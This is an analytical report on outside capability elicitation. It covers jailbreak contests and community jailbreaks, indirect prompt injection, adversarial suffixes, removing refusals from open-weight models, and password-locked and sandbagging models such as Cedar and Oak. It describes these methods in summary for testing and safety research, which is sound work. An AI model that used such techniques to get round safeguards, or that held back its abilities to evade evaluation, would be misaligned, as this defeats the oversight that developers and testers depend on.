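*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested what jailbreaks from ordinary online communities achieve, as opposed to those written to win contests. Its software searched Discord, Reddit, GitHub, X and security forums between January and May 2025 and found 352 candidate jailbreaks, of which 312 were usable and 198 remained after near-duplicates were removed. The software then changed each prompt in 71 ways, such as translating or encoding the text, or adding an emotional appeal, a claim of expertise or a role to play. It sent the altered prompts to nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic and classified the responses.

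The models refused 52.9% of the time and produced harmful content 2.0% of the time. Nearly all the other responses were ambiguous or only partly compliant. Prompts from Discord produced harmful content most often (2.8%), followed by those from Reddit (2.1%), the security forums (1.7%) and GitHub (1.3%).

The 2.8% Discord figure is the share of single runs that succeeded, where a run gives one altered version of a prompt to one model once. It doesn't measure how many Discord jailbreaks work or how many of the people there are skilled. Each original prompt has 71 versions tested on nine models, so it accounts for 71 × 9 = 639 runs. A jailbreak that worked on two of the models in five of its versions would succeed in only 10 of those runs, or 1.6%, yet anyone using either of those two models would have a working jailbreak.

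The alterations probably lowered the score of some good attacks. A prompt that depends on careful wording may lose its effect when software scrambles the letters. ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, succeeded in only 1.2% of runs, compared with 4.9% for emotional manipulation. The software also never followed up on the half-compliant answers that the models gave in almost 45% of runs, where a human jailbreaker would write a second message.

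Gasmi and colleagues report 199,368 runs, although 198 prompts at 639 runs each should have produced 126,522. They attribute the excess to retries after technical failures. But 199,368 is exactly 312 × 639, so they appear to have tested the full set of 312 prompts, including duplicates. If they did, widely copied prompts counted more than once.

The paper also gives success rates much higher than 2%, at 11.3% for prompts that its scoring system rated low-risk and 16.9% for those it rated moderate-risk. These rates come from 22,152 tests (312 × 71), and the paper doesn't explain why the denominator is different. The rates would make sense if a test counted as a success whenever an altered prompt worked on at least one of the nine models. If so, altered prompts worked on at least one model about 14% of the time.

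The ranking of the platforms deserves some caution too. Gasmi and colleagues attribute Discord's lead to people refining attacks together in real time. This agrees with the role Open Measures gives Discord, but the experiment didn't test it. Discord's prompts were mostly psychological and GitHub's mostly technical, so the kind of attack could explain the gap. The differences between platforms were also small by the study's own measure of effect size. The sample covers only public forums in English. Gasmi and colleagues suspect that people keep the most powerful attacks private, and contests that pay for the first break of a model give them a reason to do so.

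### Typical and exceptional skill

Much of the apparent conflict between the contest and the bulk test disappears once the rates have the same denominator.

| Attacks | Success rate | What counts as one trial |
|---|---|---|
| Discord prompts tested by Gasmi and colleagues | 2.8% | One altered prompt, sent once to one model |
| Arena contest, by attempt | 3.4% | One attempt by a participant |
| Arena contest, by session | 12.7% | One session, which could include several attempts |
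| Best Arena attacks, replayed | 20–60% | One scenario, attacked once |

Per attempt, the contestants who broke everything did only slightly better than software replaying mangled Discord posts. The tasks were different, so the closeness of the two figures may be partly a coincidence. But it does show that a success rate of 2 or 3% is compatible with a very effective group of attackers, provided that they keep going. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

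1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, a 3.4% success rate per attempt would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and a 97% chance within 100. Real attempts are not independent, because a good jailbreaker learns from each refusal and improves the next attempt, while a poor one keeps trying the same idea. Neither experiment measured how individuals improved from one attempt to the next, which would be the most direct evidence of skill.

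The last row of the table better shows the gap between typical and exceptional work. As with the Discord prompts, the researchers replayed attacks that other people had written, in the same year and against several of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4.5. The selected contest attacks succeeded at least seven times as often as the Discord prompts. Some of this difference comes from selection, since the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked in scenarios like the ones they then tested. Some may come from indirect injection, which was easier. Even so, the best entrants evidently produced far stronger attacks than the average community post.

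In the Arena contest, attacks that beat the most resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones. In the bulk test, only 16.9% of the alterations succeeded more than 2% of the time across several model families. Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant in the contest, but in the bulk test attacks succeeded against them about twice as often as against OpenAI's. A jailbreaker's success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows the models, the tasks and the judge.

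The quality of the typical post has little bearing on whether some outsiders are very good at jailbreaking. An organisation looking for testers would choose individuals, and a handful may be enough. The low averages do suggest that belonging to a jailbreaking community is poor evidence of skill. Repeated success in contests, against models the person couldn't identify, is much better evidence.

Even that record mostly shows skill at getting past rules. The 2025 contest required more than HackAPrompt did, because an attack often counted only if the agent used its tools correctly. But buying an item or opening a file is easy for these agents, so almost all the difficulty was in getting them to comply. A contestant could win without ever helping a model solve a problem it would otherwise have got wrong.

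### A smaller pool for harder attacks

When the Arena opened in 2024, most of its targets were chatbots. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that contestants could break models from Chinese companies within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants usually broke them within about a day. Companies have since made their models more robust and turned them into agents. An attacker may now have to plant text on a website and predict how an agent will come across it and what the agent will do next. Fredrikson says setting up such attacks takes far more technical expertise, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it.

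He gave no count of those people. The community's total is still about 15,000, although he says it would "definitely" be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep members engaged. Gray Swan benefits from a large, skilled community, which makes his admission more believable. But he also has a commercial reason to make it, because Gray Swan sells Shade, an automated attacker that it trains on Arena data, and a shortage of human attackers would help sales.

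The claim is also plausible for other reasons. Most early jailbreakers did it for fun and spent an afternoon at most on an attack. Even UK AISI's experts now need far longer to break a model than they once did. As attacks take longer and fail more often, people who do it for fun have less reason to continue, even if they could learn the new techniques. The Melbourne lawyer, who had no technical job, beat everyone else at attacking the models in the original Arena, but it is unclear whether a similar newcomer could do the same against today's agents.

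Fredrikson says an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could get "pretty competent without years and years of experience". He had reason to be encouraging, since he was promoting a relaunched Arena with beginners' challenges and training certificates. Still, the basics can remain easy to learn even if the pool of top attackers shrinks. The new Arena also lets top performers join the company's paid testing work. For people outside the AI companies, this would come close to an apprenticeship, with set tasks, quick correction and more experienced colleagues.

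Its first big contest opened on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes and is entirely about indirect prompt injection. New scenarios were due each week until 2 November. A person must be in charge of every agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. Supervising agents this way is useful practice for official testing, where agents have also strayed beyond their tasks.

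Agent contests may also teach jailbreakers skills used in other kinds of elicitation. To hijack an agent, a contestant has to understand how it reads documents, calls its tools and reacts when something fails, and people who build harnesses need to know the same things. But the contestant wants to divert the agent from its task, while a capability tester wants it to finish. The public Arena also uses only models with their safeguards in place. Gray Swan sometimes offers models without safeguards in private contests, where participants it has vetted and who have signed confidentiality agreements could practise eliciting what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

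## Open-weight fine-tuners and what they can draw out of a model

Gray Swan vets people before letting them work with a model that has no safeguards. With an open-weight model, anyone can download it and train the refusals away without being vetted. They can also train it to do a task better, whereas a prompter can change only the model's input.

Fine-tuning is useful when a model has an ability but doesn't show it by default. The model may, for example, answer in the wrong format or give up early. A prompter has to search for words that bring out the better behaviour, while a fine-tuner can train the model on a few good answers. But training can also teach a model something new, so a higher score afterwards doesn't always mean that the model already had the ability.

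### Training a model at home

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, and the computer has to store several extra values for each one during training. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, but ordinary fine-tuning takes more than 100. The best graphics cards for home computers have 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory.

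Hobbyists get round this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original matrix W alone and trains a small correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

new matrix = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they hold 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. The computer needs the extra values only for the numbers in B and A, so it no longer needs most of the extra memory. A variant called QLoRA also stores the original weights less precisely. At four bits per weight, the 7-billion-parameter model shrinks to about 3.5 gigabytes, and a single consumer graphics card can train it.

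The finished correction is a small file that people post online for others to add to their own copies of the model. Fine-tuners also have an advantage over people who prompt closed models, because the model they work on changes only when they change it. They can ask it the same questions before and after each experiment and know that any difference beyond chance comes from what they did.

### How hobbyists lengthened the context window

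The best-documented hobbyist discovery, from 2023, concerns the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. A short window limits an agent on a long task because the agent needs to see its earlier commands and their results. Meta's first LLaMA models had a window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and broke down on anything much longer.

The trouble came from the way LLaMA keeps track of word order. It marks a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, and each pair turns at its own speed. For the token at position m, pair d turns through an angle of m × θ, where

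θ = b^(−2d/D)

Here D is how many numbers the model rotates, and b is 10,000. The first pair turns by one radian per token. The last pairs turn so slowly that they don't complete one turn in 2,048 tokens. In a longer text, these slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training.

In June 2023, a hobbyist who posts as kaiokendev described a fix that divides every position by a scale factor. With a factor of 4, the model treats the 8,000th token as the 2,000th, so all the angles fall within the range used in training. kaiokendev used this to extend LLaMA's window to about 8,000 tokens. The unfinished write-up included a warning to expect mistakes.

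On 27 June, kaiokendev added a note that researchers at Meta had found the same thing. Their paper, *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023), acknowledges the blog post as concurrent work, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that began on Discord, credits both. Meta could test the idea much more widely, using models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and reaching context windows of 32,768 tokens.

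A Reddit user called bloc97 soon posted an improvement on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models themselves. Dividing every position by four leaves neighbouring tokens only a quarter of a step apart, which makes it hard for the model to tell their order. bloc97 proposed raising b instead. For the first pair, d is 0, so θ is 1 whatever the value of b, and the model can still separate neighbours. A larger b slows the other pairs, and it has the most effect on the slowest ones, which caused the trouble. The method became known as "NTK-aware" scaling, after neural tangent kernel theory, the source of bloc97's reasoning. It took three lines of code, and with it LLaMA 7B could read 4,096 tokens without fine-tuning.

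bloc97 had worked out the formula over lunch and did not have the money or time to test it with fine-tuning. The evidence in the post was a graph of perplexity on 40 long prompts. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a perplexity of 7 is like choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The post included the code, so other people could check the claim themselves. A contributor to llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models at home, measured a perplexity of 10.39 with kaiokendev's method and 7.03 with bloc97's, both without fine-tuning. The same contributor also pointed out a serious fault, which was that fine-tuning with the new method did not converge.

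bloc97 then released a version that treats each pair according to how many full turns it makes in the original window. For Llama models, it leaves a pair alone if it makes more than 32 turns, applies kaiokendev's method in full if it makes less than one, and blends the two in between. Another Reddit user, emozilla, proposed increasing the scale factor only as the text grows, so that short texts are unaffected. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, emozilla also opened a thread on one of kaiokendev's pages with the title "Work on a paper".

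That September, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) published *YaRN*, which described the forum methods and added a small adjustment to the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier tokens. Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle were bloc97 and emozilla, and by then both were at Nous Research, a group that fine-tunes open models. The team trained Llama 2 models for 400 steps, or about 1.7 billion tokens given their batch sizes, which is less than 0.1% of what Meta had used to train the models. Another 200 steps extended the window to 128,000 tokens. They report that YaRN needs a tenth as many tokens as earlier methods.

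*PoSE* (2023), a paper by a separate team, tested several of these methods. Perplexity rose sharply at 16,000 tokens with NTK-aware scaling but kept falling as the window grew with YaRN. *YaRN* also passed peer review at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

Peng and colleagues say that Alibaba's Qwen 7B used emozilla's forum method and that Meta's Code Llama used another, NTK-aware scaling. Meta may well have developed its version independently, though. Code Llama's developers did raise b, to 1 million, but they gave the change a different name, and Meta researchers who made the same kind of change to Llama 2 traced it to their own early experiments.

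Even so, a few people on public forums matched one result from a major lab and improved on it within weeks. This is better evidence of outside elicitation skill than a jailbreak, because they made a model more useful on ordinary text and other people reproduced the gain. But it is the best case among a great many hobby projects, and nobody has counted the failures. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it can complete a long task. The work soon outgrew a hobby, because training on such long texts took several linked processors and the support of an organisation.

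More recent work on the problem comes from companies as well as forums. Sakana AI's *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* proposes using position signals in training and then removing them. Sakana says this avoids the heavy computation that long-context fine-tuning requires. The method shows that useful ideas still come from outside the largest labs, but Sakana's researchers are paid, so it is little evidence of what amateurs can do.

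### Uncensored models

Fine-tuners are better known for "uncensored" models, which are copies of open-weight models altered so that they rarely refuse requests. Some makers train the refusals away, and others edit the parameters that produce them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that many open models have such versions. Not all of the makers are hobbyists, since the paper's examples include several versions of DeepSeek-R1 models, one made by the search company Perplexity.

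An uncensored model is in effect a home-made helpful-only model, and it is useful for capability tests only if it answers as accurately as the original. Some makers check this and publish benchmark scores from before and after they uncensored the model. Others publish no scores, and there doesn't seem to be a count of how many makers do either.

Independent tests have given different results on how much accuracy a model loses when its refusals are removed. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, removed refusals from the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with mild tuning the model kept its score on the GPQA science questions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the testers trained their models to give helpful answers to harmful requests. Refusals again fell to near zero, but performance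 on most tests dropped significantly. The betting experiment in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* had shown a subtler side effect.

OpenAI's team may have done better because of its method, its infrastructure, or more time to tune the training. Whatever the reason, two models that never refuse can differ a lot in how much of their original ability they keep. For an organisation looking for testers, a popular uncensored model is therefore weak evidence of its maker's elicitation skill unless the maker can also show that it performs as well as the original.

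### Looking for an ability the tester has hidden

When a tester fine-tunes an ordinary model and its score rises, the tester can't know how much ability is still hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the coding test, for example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password.

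Because they could always check the score with the password, they knew how much they had missed. One way to express this is

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

Suppose a locked model scores 10% without the password and 60% with it. If fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 50%, it has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or 80%.

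On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, training repeatedly on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Using 512 examples was not much better than using 4. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a worked solution. Training on one branch of maths also recovered performance on the others.

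The examples had to be good. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often scored far below their level with the password, regardless of the number of examples. This is a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because a model may eventually surpass every person who could write an example.

Testers who can recognise good answers but can't write them can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and is trained to produce more like the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding. It worked less well on maths because the locked model was imitating Pythia, which is so bad at maths that there were few correct attempts to reinforce.

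An artificial lock may be easier to undo than a real one. In a small-scale experiment, models trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models given it later through fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that they didn't specifically try to protect their models against jailbreaks, which makes the models unsuited to comparing prompting methods.

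In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning as ways to recover abilities hidden behind a password. They strengthened the password lock with circuit-breaking, which changes the model's internal processing as well as its answers when the password is missing. Prompting could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could on a coding task with the stronger lock. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access it requires.

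Researchers still use both kinds of locked model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a method that intervenes on attention heads, small components that control which earlier tokens the model draws on, without retraining the model. Writing the start of the answer for the locked model partly recovers its ability, so the researchers find the right heads by comparing the model's behaviour with and without this help. They avoid using the password because a tester who knew it wouldn't need elicitation. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it is another tool that only people with the weights can use.

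*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* also tried fine-tuning. Two of the five models in its final game, code-named Cedar and Oak, had a hidden ability. Both were based on Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than Greenblatt and colleagues used. For each test, the team chose one transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solving a task and trained on it repeatedly. Cedar then scored higher than it did with its password. Oak hid its ability only on a set of hacking challenges, where fine-tuning raised its score by about 35 percentage points and the password raised it by only 13.

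By the formula above, fine-tuning recovered about 270% of Oak's hidden performance. A result over 100% means training did more than undo the lock. It may have taught Oak something new, or brought out ability that Oak didn't use even with the password. Models with no hidden performance improved too, including one that gained 10 points on GPQA. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, but only because the opponent always played the same moves and the models could copy a winning game from the example.

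These extra gains made it harder to tell which models were holding back. They are less of a problem for a tester who wants to know the most an attacker could do with a model, because the attacker could train it too. The tic-tac-toe scores are the exception, because they reflect memorised moves rather than skill at the game.

Hobbyists could do much of this themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues mostly used models with about 7 billion parameters and published their code, so a good home computer is enough to practise on a locked model. Unlike in jailbreaking contests, the fine-tuner can use the password at the end to see how much ability was left to find.

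### A fine-tuning effort with a large budget

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI used much greater resources to study how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods.

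They covered biology and cybersecurity, and left out AI self-improvement because they judged the model far from dangerous in that area. For biology, they trained it to answer questions with a web browser, using public and private datasets and lab protocols in which another OpenAI model, o3, had planted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges from public competitions and gave it a command line and a browser, with websites that contained solutions blocked.

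They compared the fine-tuned model with o3, with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and, in biology, with human experts. On OpenAI's biology tests, it beat o3 on one test by a point and lost on the rest. It did about as well as o3 on four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without extra training.

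The released model scored 0 on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After training, it exceeded the experts' score of about 20%. It still scored below the experts' 54% on finding mistakes in lab protocols, even though the team had built training data to address that weakness. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing refusals and letting the model use a browser.

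Neither of those helped in cybersecurity. The model had never refused the hacking challenges, and looking things up online helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Training raised its score on the hardest challenges slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance. In simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it had hints. The team also tried training on successful transcripts and letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps, but neither raised scores by more than four points.

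OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded from this evidence that the fine-tuned model did not reach its "High" danger level in either field. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this result. The study may also have missed some of the model's ability. Many failures in the hacking challenges came from poor use of time and tools, such as giving up too soon or misjudging when a command would time out. Better harnesses sometimes fix such problems, and Wallace and colleagues admit that theirs was simple. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with those models.

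Outside reviewers did improve the study. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined the methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, seven of them about elicitation. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of those seven, including all four that METR considered urgent. One was to train on biology data more like ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in protocols, and OpenAI did this with the data containing planted errors. METR also asked for extra checks on the test, and OpenAI fixed a version that had overstated performance and reran every model.

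The review was narrow because OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR's reviewers worked from a draft paper, transcripts and a description of the training data, and didn't train the model themselves. OpenAI says it asked outsiders to review the work because repeating it would have taken a lot of resources. The review shows that people outside a company can spot weaknesses in its elicitation, but METR's staff are professional testers, so it doesn't show that hobbyists can.

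### What hobbyists could repeat

A skilled hobbyist could repeat some of OpenAI's study. The table gives a rough division, based on what each part requires.

| Part of the study | Within a hobbyist's reach? |
|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Yes on smaller models, with some risk to accuracy |
| Collecting public biology data and old hacking challenges | Yes |
| Testing different harnesses and numbers of attempts | Yes, with rented hardware for the larger model |
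| Reinforcement learning on the 120-billion-parameter model while it browses | No |
| Private biology data and the data behind OpenAI's research agent | No |
| Expert scores for comparison | Rarely |

The first obstacle for a hobbyist is the model's size. Even at four bits per parameter, a 120-billion-parameter model takes up about 60 gigabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold, and reinforcement learning requires the model to make many long attempts at every task. Hiring experts is also expensive. For one of the biology tests, OpenAI had specialists with PhDs write up lab protocols they had used themselves, and 12 experts answered the questions to provide human scores for comparison. A hobbyist could probably download a benchmark that includes expert scores, but not create one in a field where none exists.

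Removing refusals, which hobbyists do routinely, produced a large part of the gains in biology, but the long, expensive training on hacking challenges produced very little improvement. Nobody could have known the training would help so little before OpenAI did it, and a hobbyist who had skipped it would have had much weaker grounds for saying the model was not dangerous.

### When the tester has no weights

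Fine-tuners can train a model only if they have its weights or access to a fine-tuning service. Many of the models that official testers most want to examine are closed, and a company may offer no fine-tuning for its newest model or restrict what outsiders can train it to do. A fine-tuner with only a chat window can still write good examples for the prompt, but cannot use training, the method that worked best on the locked models.

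*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives some idea of how much access to training matters, because its testers worked first without it and then with it. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one model out of five correctly. In the second, they had 80 person-hours and could train the same models. They got two out of five right, including Cedar, which they had missed before. But they now judged Oak harmless after correctly flagging it in the first phase, partly because they ran out of time to set up training for tasks that involve tools. They later estimated that one example would have been enough to expose Oak. Access to training helped, but the testers also needed the engineering skill to use it quickly.

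A developer can solve part of the problem without handing over the weights by running training that outsiders have designed. OpenAI did something close to this when it added the kind of biology data that METR had asked for. The outsiders then need to know what to train on and how to interpret the results, while the company supplies the computers.

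## Academic red-teamers

Outsiders who design an experiment for a company to run have to explain and defend it, which university researchers already do as part of their job. They attack the same models as hobbyists, but they also have to convince reviewers that an attack works. A paper normally describes the method, the requests and how the researchers scored the answers. It also compares the attack with a baseline, meaning how well existing methods do on the same requests. Few early jailbreakers kept records that would have allowed such a comparison.

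Academic red-teaming can be cheap. For the StrongREJECT benchmark, Souly and colleagues collected jailbreaks from social media and earlier papers, compared their grader with seven others, and paid human raters until a $2,500 budget ran out. Running and grading a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests in the benchmark took about 15 minutes and cost less than a dollar.

Published results can still be wrong, and Souly and colleagues suspected that people who develop jailbreaks exaggerate their success more often than not. But a paper can give other people much more to check than a screenshot on Discord does. The Scots Gaelic paper described its attack and printed an example of the output, so another team could repeat the test and find the fault.

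### Attacks written by software

Academics often build software that finds attacks, whereas a hobbyist would write prompts by hand. The best-known example is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson. Their software searched for strings of characters that, when added to a request, made open-weight models comply. On his website, Zou reports that the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time). According to Forbes, the flaw has since been fixed.

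The team therefore didn't need inside access to the closed models. They could develop the attack on models anyone can download and then try it on the closed ones. PAIR, the automated rewriting attack, also came from a university group.

Software makes it easier to compare models, because it can make the same number of attempts on each, while human attackers get better as they go. But software optimizes only for the goal it is given. PAIR is designed to get a model to comply, and the model often complies with a wrong answer. If an automated attack fails, a person with a different idea may still succeed.

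### Interviews with 22 red-teamers

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to bring out harmful behaviour. To find participants, the researchers searched two sites where people share datasets and code, and found 107 suitable projects. They ranked these by downloads, citations and similar measures, and sent 76 invitations, starting with the highest-ranked projects.

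Fifteen of the 22 who accepted were PhD students. The others included a postdoc, three people in research jobs, an entrepreneur, an undergraduate and a high-school student. They lived in eight countries and all had computer science backgrounds. None had been red-teaming language models for long. Six had about two years' experience, seven had one year, and many of the rest had only a few months. People can evidently start producing public work in this field quickly, although the interviews didn't measure their skill.

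Several interviewees became interested in red-teaming after watching ordinary users get round safeguards. One had seen Reddit users share conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another found an online community discussing how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot, collected the posts with colleagues and sorted the risks they saw into six types. The academics turned attacks that hobbyists had found into data other people could use. Other interviewees came to red-teaming through a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, or through work on whether models meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

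Some wanted to apply technical skills they already had. A postdoc with a machine-learning background said he didn't much like research that was "all about rewriting prompts", because it contributed little to the technology. His attitude helps to explain why academics automate attacks. But a tester who shares it may do too little rewording in a capability test, and Zhu and colleagues found that rewording a prompt could greatly raise a model's score.

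#### Two ideas of what red-teaming is

Twenty of the interviewees treated red-teaming as a search. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so they looked for efficient ways to explore the space. They judged a method by how often its attacks succeeded, how much of the space it covered and how varied the successful prompts were. The other two treated red-teaming as detecting bad content. One looked for contradictions in a dialogue and the other for hate speech, and both measured results against labels that defined in advance what counted as harmful.

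Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute this split to training, linking the search view to reinforcement learning and the detection view to natural language processing. The sample only partly supports this. Both people with the detection view worked on language, but so did at least a dozen of those with the search view, and only two of the 22 listed reinforcement learning as their expertise. The search view seems to have been the usual one regardless of training.

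This view is also useful for capability testing, since a tester has to search for the combination of prompts, tools and settings that gets the best work out of a model. But a red-teamer tries to find many different ways to make a model misbehave, while a capability tester wants the one approach that solves the hardest task. Practice at finding many failures may not teach someone when to persist with a single difficult problem.

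#### How they choose data and judge answers

Ten of the interviewees reused existing datasets, sometimes to compare their results fairly with earlier papers. This is good scientific practice, but it also spreads the faults of the original data. Two of the ten took requests from AdvBench, a popular collection of 520 forbidden prompts. Souly and colleagues had found that 24 of these ask for bomb-making instructions. An interviewee who used another dataset, BeaverTails, said most of its harmful actions were reworded versions of one another.

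Duplicate requests can distort an attack's success rate. Suppose 40 of a dataset's 100 requests are versions of the same one. An attack that works on all 40 and on half of the other 60 succeeds 70% of the time. If the repeated request counts only once, the attack succeeds on 31 of 61 requests, or 51%. Some interviewees did check the prompts they inherited. One removed 100 prompts about copyright from another benchmark because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them.

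Judging the answers was harder. An undergraduate said that jailbreaks "aren't always as harmful as they seem", because a model may give inaccurate or fictional instructions. He scored answers with three graders, including StrongREJECT, but found that a language-model grader could score the same prompt differently between runs. Another interviewee complained that people use such graders without checking that they suit the task.

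Eight of the 22 used some human evaluation, mostly by students, colleagues or paid online workers. The postdoc pointed out that only a professional could judge instructions for making poison gas, yet none of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. This is a serious gap when testing for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, for example, relied on biology specialists.

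Most of the interviewees also tested only one request and one reply at a time, and only three studied longer conversations. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, though, cite work by Singhania and colleagues in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns. Agents work in many steps, so people used to testing single replies would have more to learn before they could test agents.

The study can't show whether researchers inside AI companies do any of this better, because only three of the 16 people the team invited from industry took part. The team also left out datasets about security exploits and code generation, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who test hacking ability, who might well have different habits.

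### From universities to testing jobs

Several academics have moved from this kind of research into official or commercial testing, including Alexandra Souly, the first author of StrongREJECT. Her profile at MATS, a research training programme, says she studied mathematics at Cambridge and machine learning at University College London, then interned at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. She was once a software engineer at Microsoft, and now works on UK AISI's Red Team, where she has contributed to tests of models before release.

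In *AgentHarm*, Souly, Winsor and colleagues extended the idea behind StrongREJECT to agents. The benchmark has 110 malicious tasks in areas such as fraud and cybercrime. To score well, a jailbroken agent must still be able to complete a multi-step task. Souly took a question about measurement from a university project into government work, along with her knowledge of attacks.

Xander Davies took a different route. According to *Xander Davies*, a profile by OATML, his machine-learning group at Oxford, he studied computer science at Harvard and joined the founding team of UK AISI, where he set up and led the team that attacks the safeguards of frontier models. He began his PhD at Oxford in 2024. MATS's *Xander Davies* lists him as the current head of the institute's Red Teaming group. He was leading official attacks on frontier models without a doctorate, so he must have got some of his training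 in the government job.

Davies is the first author of the paper on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the attack that got past Anthropic's filters with almost no loss of accuracy. He has also published with Robert Kirk, who has a PhD from University College London. According to MATS, Kirk studied how models generalise after fine-tuning and is acting leader of a UK AISI sub-team that looks for harmful tendencies in models. His doctoral research is closer to capability elicitation than most jailbreak research, because a tester who fine-tunes a model needs to know what else the training will change.

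Attack research at Carnegie Mellon University led to a company, Gray Swan. Kolter heads the university's machine learning department, and Fredrikson is also a professor there. They had spent more than a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack, according to the company's announcement *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026). Forbes reports that their 2023 discovery gave them the idea for Gray Swan. AI Frontiers' *Andy Zou* lists their PhD student Zou as a co-founder and the company's chief technology officer. Zifan Wang, who also co-wrote the paper, joined a research team at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

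Before the attack paper, Zou had also helped create MMLU, the multiple-choice exam used in the password experiments. It covers 57 subjects and became one of the most widely used tests of language models. His record shows that one person can learn both to attack models and to measure what they know while at university, though writing exam questions differs from building a harness for an agent.

The American government institute, CAISI, also employs academics, but they haven't all specialised in attacks. Ben Edelman has a computer science PhD from Harvard and studied how models learn, according to TechCongress' *Ben Edelman*. He now leads the CAISI team that tracks how vulnerable AI systems are to attack, as NIST's *Benjamin Edelman (Fed)* (2024) confirms. Tony Wang, an MIT PhD student, is a closer match for an academic red-teamer. He helped find a way to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger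 than any human player, by tricking it into serious blunders, according to *Tony Wang*, a profile by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The profile also lists him with NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, but gives no role or dates.

These careers show that people can learn enough outside AI companies to get testing jobs and, in some cases, lead teams. They don't show how often this happens, because researchers who tried this work and weren't good at it don't have profiles as official testers. Most of the jobs also involve attacking safeguards. Souly's contribution to pre-release tests and Zou's work on MMLU go beyond that, but neither shows that universities routinely teach people to get the best performance from an agent.

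### How much they owed to AI companies

A sceptic could object that these researchers were not really outsiders. University researchers often do internships at AI companies, accept their grants and write papers with their staff. If they learned the important parts of elicitation there, their careers are weak evidence of what people can learn elsewhere.

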